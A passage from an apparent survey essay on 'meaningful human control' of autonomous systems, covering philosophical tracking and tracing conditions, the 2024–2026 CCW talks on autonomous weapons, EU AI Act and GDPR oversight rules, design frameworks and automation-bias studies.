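The normative reading also seems to change Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict that a commander can have full control over a deliberately unlawful attack. The danger to civilians is a normative reason, and her weapon does not respond to it, so the weapon would fail the tracking condition even though she is clearly to blame. Perhaps the best way to keep the verdict is to count the commander as part of the system. Fischer and Ravizza require only that a mechanism be able to respond to reasons, and she could have responded to the danger by leaving the weapon in storage.

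Kozlovski doubts that a system should always ignore motivating reasons. It seems sensible for a car to refuse if its passenger tells it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But if a gambling addict asks to go to a casino, where he will lose the money for his child's education, many people would think the car should take him, despite his strong normative reasons not to go.

One way to separate these cases is a moral operational design domain, an idea Kozlovski takes from *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper for developers. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car may drive. The moral version also specifies which situations and reasons the car should deal with. For example, the car might have to stay off lawns except in an emergency, and disregard the merits of the passenger's destination. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful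 Human Control* (2026) adds that control and responsibility should pass properly to a human when a situation falls outside this domain.

Veluwenkamp could also answer the casino case directly. People are entitled to run their own lives, so a passenger's choice of destination is itself a normative reason to take him there. This saves the normative reading but makes it less informative. A designer who accepts this reading still has to decide how much weight to give a person's own choice against the harm it will do, as does whoever draws the boundary of a moral operational design domain.

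### Can shared reasons identify who is responsible?

Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons but finds that they create a problem elsewhere in the theory. Some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they refer to the person who has them. A woman who visits her mother because it is *her* mother has an agent-relative reason. If she goes because the visit will produce happiness, her reason is agent-neutral, and she would have just as much reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, so that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone.

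His argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, then no reasons belong to the operator and not the designer, so tracking them cannot single anyone out.
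4. The theory is therefore incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp imagines a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, we may know which rule it followed and still not know who should answer for the death. The second premise comes from supporters of the theory, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who is in control.

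He sees three ways forward. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but many people would reject this because they accept some form of consequentialism. Another is to go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are states of mind, but the theory would then lose the support it gets from accounts of individual responsibility. He prefers to give up the second premise. A system would still have to track the relevant normative reasons, but the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

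A simpler argument for this last option does not depend on any view about agent-neutrality. A car that brakes for a pedestrian is responding to her reason not to be run over, but she is not responsible for how the car drives. So the people whose reasons a system tracks need not be the people responsible for it, even if every reason belongs to someone.

The drawback is that tracking then has less to do with control by humans, because it requires only that the system act on good reasons. Kozlovski calls it a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values. If a system tracked good reasons perfectly, and one of its engineers understood it and accepted responsibility for it, it would be under meaningful human control even if its user wanted it to do something else.

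### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by arguing that the reasons an agent should track come from the roles of the person who instructs it. The head of the research group has to protect unpublished work because she is a member of her institution, and to make time for certain students because she supervises them. The confidentiality norm enters her instructions through her position, even if everyone has some reason to want manuscripts kept confidential. The reasons in her instructions are therefore agent-relative "by construction", and she is responsible for them.

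They accept that this narrows the theory to cases where there is such a person. Their analysis of responsibility covers one human who supervises one or more agents, but does not yet extend to several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with each other, or an institution that is in charge. This is a large concession because it leaves out many of the cases the theory was developed for, such as armies, which are institutions, and self-driving cars, which have to respond to their passengers, the law and everyone else on the road. It is also unclear how much of private life the reply covers, since someone who asks an assistant to choose a film is hardly acting in a role.

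Even for the research group, the reply may not do what Baum and colleagues want. A utilitarian could agree that the group's head should look after these students, and say that this is only because she is in the best position to do it. She is singled out because she holds the job and wrote the agent's instructions. We can know these facts before we look at any of the reasons in the instructions, and they are the sort of facts that tracing is concerned with. If two people supervised the same students, their roles would give them the same reasons, and we would have to ask which of them had set up the agent to find out who was responsible. The reply therefore seems closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred option than it did at first.

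### When reasons do not favour one option

All these proposals assume that the relevant reasons, once identified, will favour a particular action. Kozlovski argues that they often do not. He uses "reasons underdetermination" for cases where the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. His main example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If neither is better, it does not follow that they are equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law ought to settle the choice, and it may well not.

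Options can sometimes be compared without a common unit of measurement. Justice has no unit, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas. The lack of a unit therefore doesn't fully explain why some choices are hard, and a lack of information doesn't always explain it either. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and bad conditions. The officer might know everything relevant and still find both negotiation and punishment reasonable.

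None of the earlier proposals solves this problem. Restricting a system to normative reasons does not help, because the reasons for becoming a lawyer or a clarinettist are already normative. A moral operational design domain removes some reasons but can leave the rest just as indecisive. Kozlovski thinks the proximity scale could decide such cases only if each reason's position were a score for its weight, and he finds it absurd to calculate the right response to a mutiny this way. His objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters. But ordering reasons by distance cannot help either when the competing reasons are equally distant, as justice and reconciliation seem to be in the officer's case.

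The problem also affects the conditionals used to express tracking. The second of them, ¬R □→ ¬H, requires a weapon to attack whenever the reasons do not count decisively against it, and so even when they are not decisive either way. To avoid this, let A mean that the reasons count decisively in favour of attacking, and replace the pair with:

- R □→ H: if the reasons counted decisively against the attack, it would hold its fire.
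- A □→ ¬H: if they counted decisively in favour of the attack, it would not.

These conditionals don't specify what the weapon does when neither R nor A is true. A weapon that always attacked in such situations would track reasons as well as one that never did. Most people would presumably want the weapon to hold fire, but that is a further moral judgement, and many civilian decisions have no such obvious default.

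#### Herbert's decision

Kozlovski uses a hiring case to show how the problem affects tracing. Herbert, who has the final say on hiring at his company, chooses Abigail over April, and April complains of discrimination. A panel finds Herbert responsible. The finding could mean that people can fairly blame him (accountability), that he is the person who can explain the decision (answerability), or that the decision expresses his own values (attributability).

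In a version that Kozlovski takes from a 2022 paper by Kevin Baum and others, Herbert rejects April because software recommends rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He cannot see why it made the recommendation. He does not seem responsible in any of these senses, since he did not know about the discrimination, cannot explain it and does not share the values behind it. An obvious remedy is for the software to display the reasons for its recommendations, so that Herbert can reject bad ones.

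Now suppose that the software is unbiased, and that Abigail has more experience while April has better references, with neither the better candidate overall. The software recommends Abigail "because of her experience". This explanation, if accurate, may be enough to show that no bad reason was involved. But it does not explain why Herbert should choose Abigail over April, since April's better references are a reason to choose her. Kozlovski makes the same point about a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to one patient and not another. The doctor cannot justify this by naming an advantage of the first patient if the second has others. She needs to know how the designers chose to weigh these advantages against each other.

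Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but suggests three directions:

- Software could detect these cases and pass them to a human.
- Designers could adopt an existing theory of hard choices. One such theory tells them to replace a vague standard, such as "best candidate", with a more precise one. Another, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, holds that a person can commit herself to one option and thereby create a new reason for choosing it.
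- Researchers could look for ways to achieve meaningful human control that do not centre on reasons.

Passing the decision to a human looks most promising for Herbert. He could then honestly tell April that both candidates were good and that he chose to put experience first. This also fits Chang's view, because software presumably cannot make a personal commitment on Herbert's behalf. But if these cases are as common as Kozlovski thinks, the software will return much of the work to Herbert. Baum and colleagues would instead let the agent choose and have its user review the record later, so that she can find cases her instructions left open and decide how to treat them in future. That may be good enough for scheduling meetings, but not for allocating organs.

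### What a designer can use

A designer can use the proximity scale as a checklist. If she lists who has a stake in the system's behaviour and what they want at each level, she is more likely to notice a missing reason, such as a driver's wish to survive the journey. She can also check whether each item is a fact that counts in favour of an action or only something a user believes.

She can then change these reasons to test whether the system responds to them. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues did this with the cyclist, using three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was already an older model. Without explicit reasons in the prompt, no version ever overtook. The researchers then added thirteen kinds of reason, with avoiding physical harm always first, and told the models to reason step by step. With these changes, the largest version overtook in all 30 runs and the smallest in 8.

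They next added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances for the largest model. A statistical model fitted to the results gave these estimates:

| Circumstances | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 1.7 seconds to a collision, nobody behind, no hurry | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to a collision | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Model told to explain itself in a few sentences | 0.2% |

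Each row changes one thing from the baseline. The model responded sensibly to the oncoming car, but it was less likely to overtake when a passenger was in a hurry, which surprised the researchers. Asking for a short explanation cut the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 65, even though the length of the explanation has no bearing on whether to overtake. An ordinary test of whether the car avoided collisions could easily have missed both results.

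A designer cannot use a test like this to find out what the right response is. Suryana and colleagues counted overtaking as right because most of the experts would overtake. If they had followed Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules, they would have counted the models' original response, which was not to cross the lines, as correct.

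## Do governments, lawyers and philosophers mean the same thing by it?

Diplomats, judges and philosophers would all agree that someone who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on does not really control the weapon, but they agree on little else. The tests for control differ, and a system can pass one and fail the others. In the philosophical theory, the test is whether somebody is morally responsible for what a system does. For the Red Cross, it is whether soldiers can limit the effects of an attack. Under the EU's AI Act, it is whether a supervisor could catch a dangerous error, and under EU data protection law, it is whether a human really took part in a decision about someone.

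### Control over weapons, or over their effects

In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in upholding the laws of war, appeals to states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". It means something fairly modest by this. Its delegate explained at talks in Geneva that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but do not necessarily require a person to control the weapon directly (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The heat-seeking shell that Article 36 discussed could meet this standard in a small area with no civilians.

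The ICRC also wants two rules that go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place.) The second rule would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike. In terms of the philosophical theory, this rule makes tracking easier because the weapon has fewer facts to get right.

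Campaigners put more weight on responsibility. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said at the same talks that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key part of that control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). This is close to the tracing condition. But the campaign also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it needs another argument for that, because a commander might understand such a weapon perfectly and accept full responsibility for using it.

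The United States prefers the term "human judgement". Its defence department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that no single level suits every weapon, and that human judgement does not require manual control. It said people can exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but it does not require a person to approve each target.

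The two vocabularies differ less than they seem to, because the ICRC accepts that people can exercise control before a weapon acts. The two sides disagree about how closely that earlier judgement must relate to a particular attack, and about whether states must accept fixed limits on what a weapon may do afterwards.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The parties to the CCW asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to agree between 2024 and 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked states in 2025 whether someone must always directly supervise a weapon while it selects and engages targets, or whether indirect control beforehand can be enough.

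The drafts became weaker over time. A version from November 2024 prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. A year later there was no such prohibition. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, the wording was "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", with the aim of making the weapons' use and effects lawful. States "should" ensure it through measures that included these:

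- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing what the law requires;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself;
- a guarantee that the system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or for it to deactivate or destroy itself.

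At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". Delegates argued about the change at length. Israel supported it because the old order made it easy to read the phrase as requiring continuing human control over the weapon. The United Kingdom argued that armed forces control their weapons through many mechanisms, only some of them human, and that human judgement is what the law really needs. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one.

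Portugal's worry seems justified. In the new word order, "human" clearly describes only the judgement, so a state could argue that a software limit on a weapon's range provides the control. Greece thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. If so, the change does less harm.

Singapore objected to another proposal, under which people would remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. It pointed out that an air defence system may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. This is a good reason not to require approval for every shot. But a person who has no time to intervene in the response to one missile may still be able to switch the system off before the next attack, so the proposal did not have to mean constant control.

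Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. Canada did not think states were obliged to apply all the measures together, whereas the ICRC insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon and that only the details vary.

The group adopted its report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. The fullest account of the final elements is in an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under these elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should suitably limit an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to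 trust a machine's output too much. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The elements do not cover weapons for which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing.

The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked the group to restore the limit on the number of engagements, but the site does not list it. Such a limit would address the concern Roff and Moyes raised in 2016, that a single approval might come to cover many separate attacks. A limit on area and time restrains this only indirectly. According to the ICRC, the group also left out a ban on weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable, despite wide support for one.

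The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, records reactions the following week. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

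It is also unclear whether the clause on control adds anything to existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had earlier moved the clause from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about obligations specific to these weapons. But Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The ICRC agrees that control over effects is not a new standard, but because it thinks existing law already requires a great deal, whereas Türkiye wanted to make sure the text would not add to its obligations.

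### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol in 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could update easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

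The conference endorsed the expert group's elements and gave the group two more years to turn them into an instrument. In 2028 the group will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 notes that the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The final document does not name those who objected, but Jurist, a legal news service, attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. Because the CCW works by consensus, one state can block a decision.

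The number of states that want a binding treaty depends on how support is counted. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives two counts, one of general support and one of support for negotiating from the group's text. Stop Killer Robots published a third count during the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiations. A UN General Assembly committee also held a vote.

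| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 163 | A UN committee's call on 29 October for CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument |
| 130 | A binding instrument in general, at some point since monitoring began |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, halfway through the conference |
| 76 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text, as of 4 September |

The figure of 130 is probably the best measure of general support for a treaty. The vote in the UN committee was larger, but it was for an instrument that might or might not be binding. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Of the 76 states in the last row, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members but far from consensus.

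Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This wording is close to the British promise that Article 36 criticised in 2013 for ruling out so little.

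### Human oversight in civilian law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 speaks of "human oversight". Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong;
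- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

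These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules.

Article 14 resembles the first half of the tracing condition because it requires the overseer to understand the system. But its stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it does not require the overseer to understand that others may blame her. An employer could satisfy it with a well-trained junior employee who assumes that her manager will be held responsible for any mistakes. Whether being aware of automation bias is enough to resist it is a separate empirical question.

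The Act also does little for someone who uses an AI system at home. Its duties fall on makers and "deployers", and its definition of deployers excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so no one has to appoint a trained overseer for them.

Data protection law focuses on the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

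The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could pay somebody to click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines revised in 2018, which require human oversight to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain has since adopted a similar test in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

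Courts have also considered whether the human's role was more than a formality. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023, ruling that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a loan applicant's score, and a bank had refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could tell applicants that it had decided nothing, and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

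Herbert, the manager in Kozlovski's example, follows hiring software that he cannot check. If he nearly always does what it recommends, a court applying this reasoning might find that the software has already made the decision. But Article 22 would not require him to be morally responsible for the decision. A reviewer can examine an application carefully, have the power to change the outcome, and still be blameless if a hidden bias misleads her.

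Unless one of its exceptions applies, EU law requires closer human attention to a refused loan than the weapons text requires for a strike. A bank employee must consider the individual case, whereas a commander may set limits in advance and let the weapon find its own targets. The two rules are therefore not a single standard that grows stricter as the stakes rise. One practical reason for the difference is that there is more time to review a loan than to respond to an incoming missile.

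### Different purposes

In *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023), Scott Robbins objects that writers use the phrase for quite different requirements. In the weapons debate alone, these include predictability, which is a property of a machine, informed decisions, which people make, and accountability, which depends on institutions. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

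These meanings can even conflict. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example rules, a self-driving car may disable its steering wheel and stop at an accident even if the driver objects. A rule like Article 14's would give the person in charge a way to override the car. Supporters of either approach would say it protects human control, but no car could satisfy both in this situation.

Jovana Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, traces much of the confusion to a missing step. People call for control without saying what it is supposed to achieve. She distinguishes five common purposes:

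- safety and precision;
- responsibility and accountability;
- morality and dignity;
- democratic engagement and consent;
- the stability of institutions.

Human control can serve accuracy, accountability or democratic consent, and each calls for different arrangements. Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 40 wrong. A human reviewer changes 30 of the decisions, correcting 10 errors but overturning 20 decisions that were right, which leaves 50 errors. If the purpose of review is accuracy, the bank should remove the reviewer or train her better. If the purpose is to let applicants put their case to someone who can answer for the result, she may be worth keeping. For democratic consent, it matters more that a legislature has debated whether banks may use such software at all.

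Davidovic's question also explains some of the disagreement in Geneva. Someone who wants fewer civilian deaths should welcome an autonomous weapon that is more accurate than soldiers, and Russia told the conference's preparatory meeting that such weapons could bring large advantages of this kind. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would want to ban these weapons from targeting people even if they made no mistakes.

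Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do state a purpose for human control, preserving moral responsibility, so Davidovic's criticism applies less to their theory than to most. But meeting their two conditions may not be enough for a lawmaker with a different purpose, such as giving rejected applicants a hearing.

### Who controls an attack?

Merel Ekelhof (2019) argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that the debate often relies on a false picture of how armies work, in which one operator looks at one target and decides whether to fire. NATO's procedure for planned attacks has six phases. The commander sets the objectives, and staff select and study possible targets. They then work out which weapons would have the desired effect and how much harm these might do to civilians. The commander approves targets and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and others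 assess the result.

Other people make most of the important judgements before a pilot takes off. The pilot may drop a guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that somebody else supplied, without seeing the building. Ekelhof describes control in such operations as distributed. Many ordinary air strikes would therefore fail a test that required full awareness, as would Horowitz and Scharre's catapults.

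This counts against reading "control over individual attacks" as a demand on one person at one moment. It may also be a problem for the tracing condition, since no single person may understand enough. An analyst may know the building, a weapons specialist the likely blast and a lawyer the rules, while the commander sees a summary of each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the commander can understand the rest by asking. That is plausible when she has hours to approve ten targets, but much less plausible if software proposes hundreds a day.

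Control distributed among several people may still be insufficient, because each may assume that somebody else has checked. Ekelhof's account shows regulators where to look for control, but they still have to decide which of these people must be able to stop an attack and what each must know.

### Responsibility gaps or control gaps?

A more radical criticism is that control should not be about closing responsibility gaps, because there are none. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) defend this view in *The risks of autonomous machines*. A responsibility gap, as they understand it, would be a harm for which blame is appropriate although nobody can be blamed. They argue that this never happens:

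1. When an autonomous machine causes harm, either somebody was at fault or nobody was.
2. If nobody was at fault, the harm is blameless, like that of many accidents. Blame is not appropriate, so nothing is missing.
3. If somebody was at fault, the blame belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, who let the machine impose too much risk.
4. In neither case is there blame that ought to fall on someone but cannot.

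Matthias's elevator fits the second step if its manufacturer tested it properly and warned its customers, and the third if it did not.

Whether the argument refutes Matthias depends partly on definitions. He counts a harm for which nobody is responsible as a gap, even if nobody was at fault. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would have to say that such a gap is not a problem. Sparrow would disagree, at least about war. If nobody was to blame for a death, he would take that as a reason not to have used the weapon.

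Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap. Autonomous machines have causal control over what they do, but they cannot have guidance control. They should therefore be built to imitate it, responding to reasons well enough to keep the risk morally acceptable. A machine that falls short of this has a control gap. For example, a car that fails to recognise pedestrians at night has one even before it hits anybody. Being able to identify the problem before anyone is harmed is an advantage over theories that begin by looking for someone to blame.

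The drawback is that the definition no longer requires a human. A machine that imitated guidance control perfectly would have no control gap, even if nobody could instruct or stop it. In Davidovic's terms, the proposal serves safety very well but does much less for accountability or dignity. Somebody must also still decide which risks are acceptable, and for whom, and a product's user, its maker and a passer-by may disagree.

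### The case for leaving the term open

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Rebecca Crootof defends using one vague phrase instead of several narrower ones. The vagueness lets states agree when they would never accept the same detailed definition, although they still disagree about what they have agreed to. She argues that existing humanitarian law can set a minimum, so that states cannot read the phrase in a way that undermines the protections they already owe to civilians.

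Laws often set a general standard without listing everything it involves. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and armies must take feasible precautions. A detailed list would also become outdated. If a 2013 rule had required a live video link to every weapon, it might now permit a weapon whose operator watches the video but understands nothing about how the weapon selects targets. The philosophical conditions are also general, so that they can fit different settings.

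But somebody has to interpret an open standard. Nobody could have worked out from Article 22 alone how much work Uber's reviewers had to do, and it took two courts, which disagreed, to resolve the case. The drivers could bring it because they knew about the decision and had a right to challenge it. People struck by a weapon are rarely in that position, and no court routinely reviews how armies choose their targets. If each state also decides for itself what form control takes, as Russia wants, the phrase will mean whatever that state already does. An open term for weapons therefore needs a firmer minimum than one for loans, and the limit on the number of engagements was a good candidate.

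## Can the conditions be built into systems, and do human supervisors meet them?

Engineers who want to meet the tracking and tracing conditions have to turn them into things they can build or organise, such as limits, displays, training and records. Researchers have worked out how to do some of this, but most of their designs still depend on a person noticing when the machine is wrong, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

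### Four properties of a controllable system

In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list four properties that a system needs. They count the people who work with an AI as part of the system.

1. The system has a moral operational design domain, and the AI stays inside it. Designers can enforce some limits directly, for example with software that keeps a drone out of an area. Moral limits are harder to enforce, so people must understand them and decide when to depart from them.
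2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. If a driver believes that the car is in control while the car treats the driver as in control, nobody is driving.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. The AI's actions link back to decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility when they made them.

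The moral domain helps with tracking because it limits the AI to situations for which its designers have worked out the relevant reasons. It also helps with tracing because everyone involved can learn from it what is morally at stake. Compatible representations mainly help with tracking, since an AI cannot respond to a reason it cannot represent. They also help people understand the system, which tracing requires.

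The links to responsible people support the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original condition requires only that a suitable person exist, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want records that allow others to find that person.

Ability and authority are harder to assign to either condition, because tracing concerns only what a person understands. A passenger might understand that her car is about to crash, and that people will blame her for switching it on, but have no brake. Ability and authority fit better with tracking, since the car cannot respond to her reasons unless she has some way to act on them. They also limit what others can fairly expect of her. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from research on human–machine systems, which says that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority and her authority should not exceed her ability.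 A driver may have the authority to take over at any time but little ability to do so, because she has lost track of the traffic or is out of practice.

### A worked case: hiring by video

One case in the paper is a company that screens job applicants by video, hoping to save money and hire more diverse staff. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software scores them by relating their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The software was trained on interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who meet it. Nobody gets an explanation of the scores, and applicants do not see them.

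To define a moral domain, the designers would have to find out what the employer and the applicants care about. The employer wants less discrimination and more applicants. The applicants may want some say in how they present themselves, which is difficult if software is judging their faces. The employer might conclude that it should not use AI to assess applicants at all.

The employer's, the applicants' and the software's definitions of competence also need to be compatible. "Teamwork" and "creativity" are vague terms that mean different things in different jobs. Here the software's standard is based on current employees, so it may favour applicants who resemble them, which would defeat the employer's aim of hiring more diverse staff.

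The employer has plenty of authority, since it sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. It has much less ability, because it sees only the finished list and cannot tell why anyone is missing from it. A manager who signs off this list is much like Herbert, who followed hiring software that he could not check. The company could help by giving her the scores earlier, with reasons, and enough time to watch some of the rejected candidates' interviews.

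Finally, the company should record who chose the training data, who set the pass mark and what they knew about the risks. If a rejected applicant complains, an investigator can trace her score back to these decisions. An explanation of the score would have to connect what she did in the interview with what the job requires.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. Having all four does not guarantee control. They treat each property as a matter of degree and do not say how much of it is enough.

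### Measuring control in automated cars

Researchers on automated driving have tried to measure how much control people have. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model that Calvert and others published in 2024 for scoring the tracing condition. They divide the driving system into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and evaluate how far each person involved can meaningfully control it. Calvert thinks such evaluations should include people far from the controls, such as designers and regulators, and notes that one framework for autonomous weapons covers only the operator.

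Rating each person separately is sensible because an average would hide cases where some people understand the system and others accept responsibility for it, but nobody does both. Any score still depends on realistic assumptions about what a driver or other supervisor will notice and do, and those assumptions have to come from studies of people.

### Do professionals catch wrong advice?

Automation bias has a long history in aviation and other monitoring work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people also show it with AI, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result.

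*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so the drop overstates the harm that wrong ones did. Even so, very experienced radiologists seem unlikely to have got more than half of these cases wrong without the AI.

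The problem may not be specific to machines. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate whichever label it had.

The mammogram experiment concerns the part of tracing that requires only that someone be in a position to understand what the system can do. The radiologists may well have met this requirement, since they could easily have known that an AI makes mistakes, even though they often failed to recognise a particular mistake. But tracking failed, because the radiologist and the AI together did not respond to what was on the scan.

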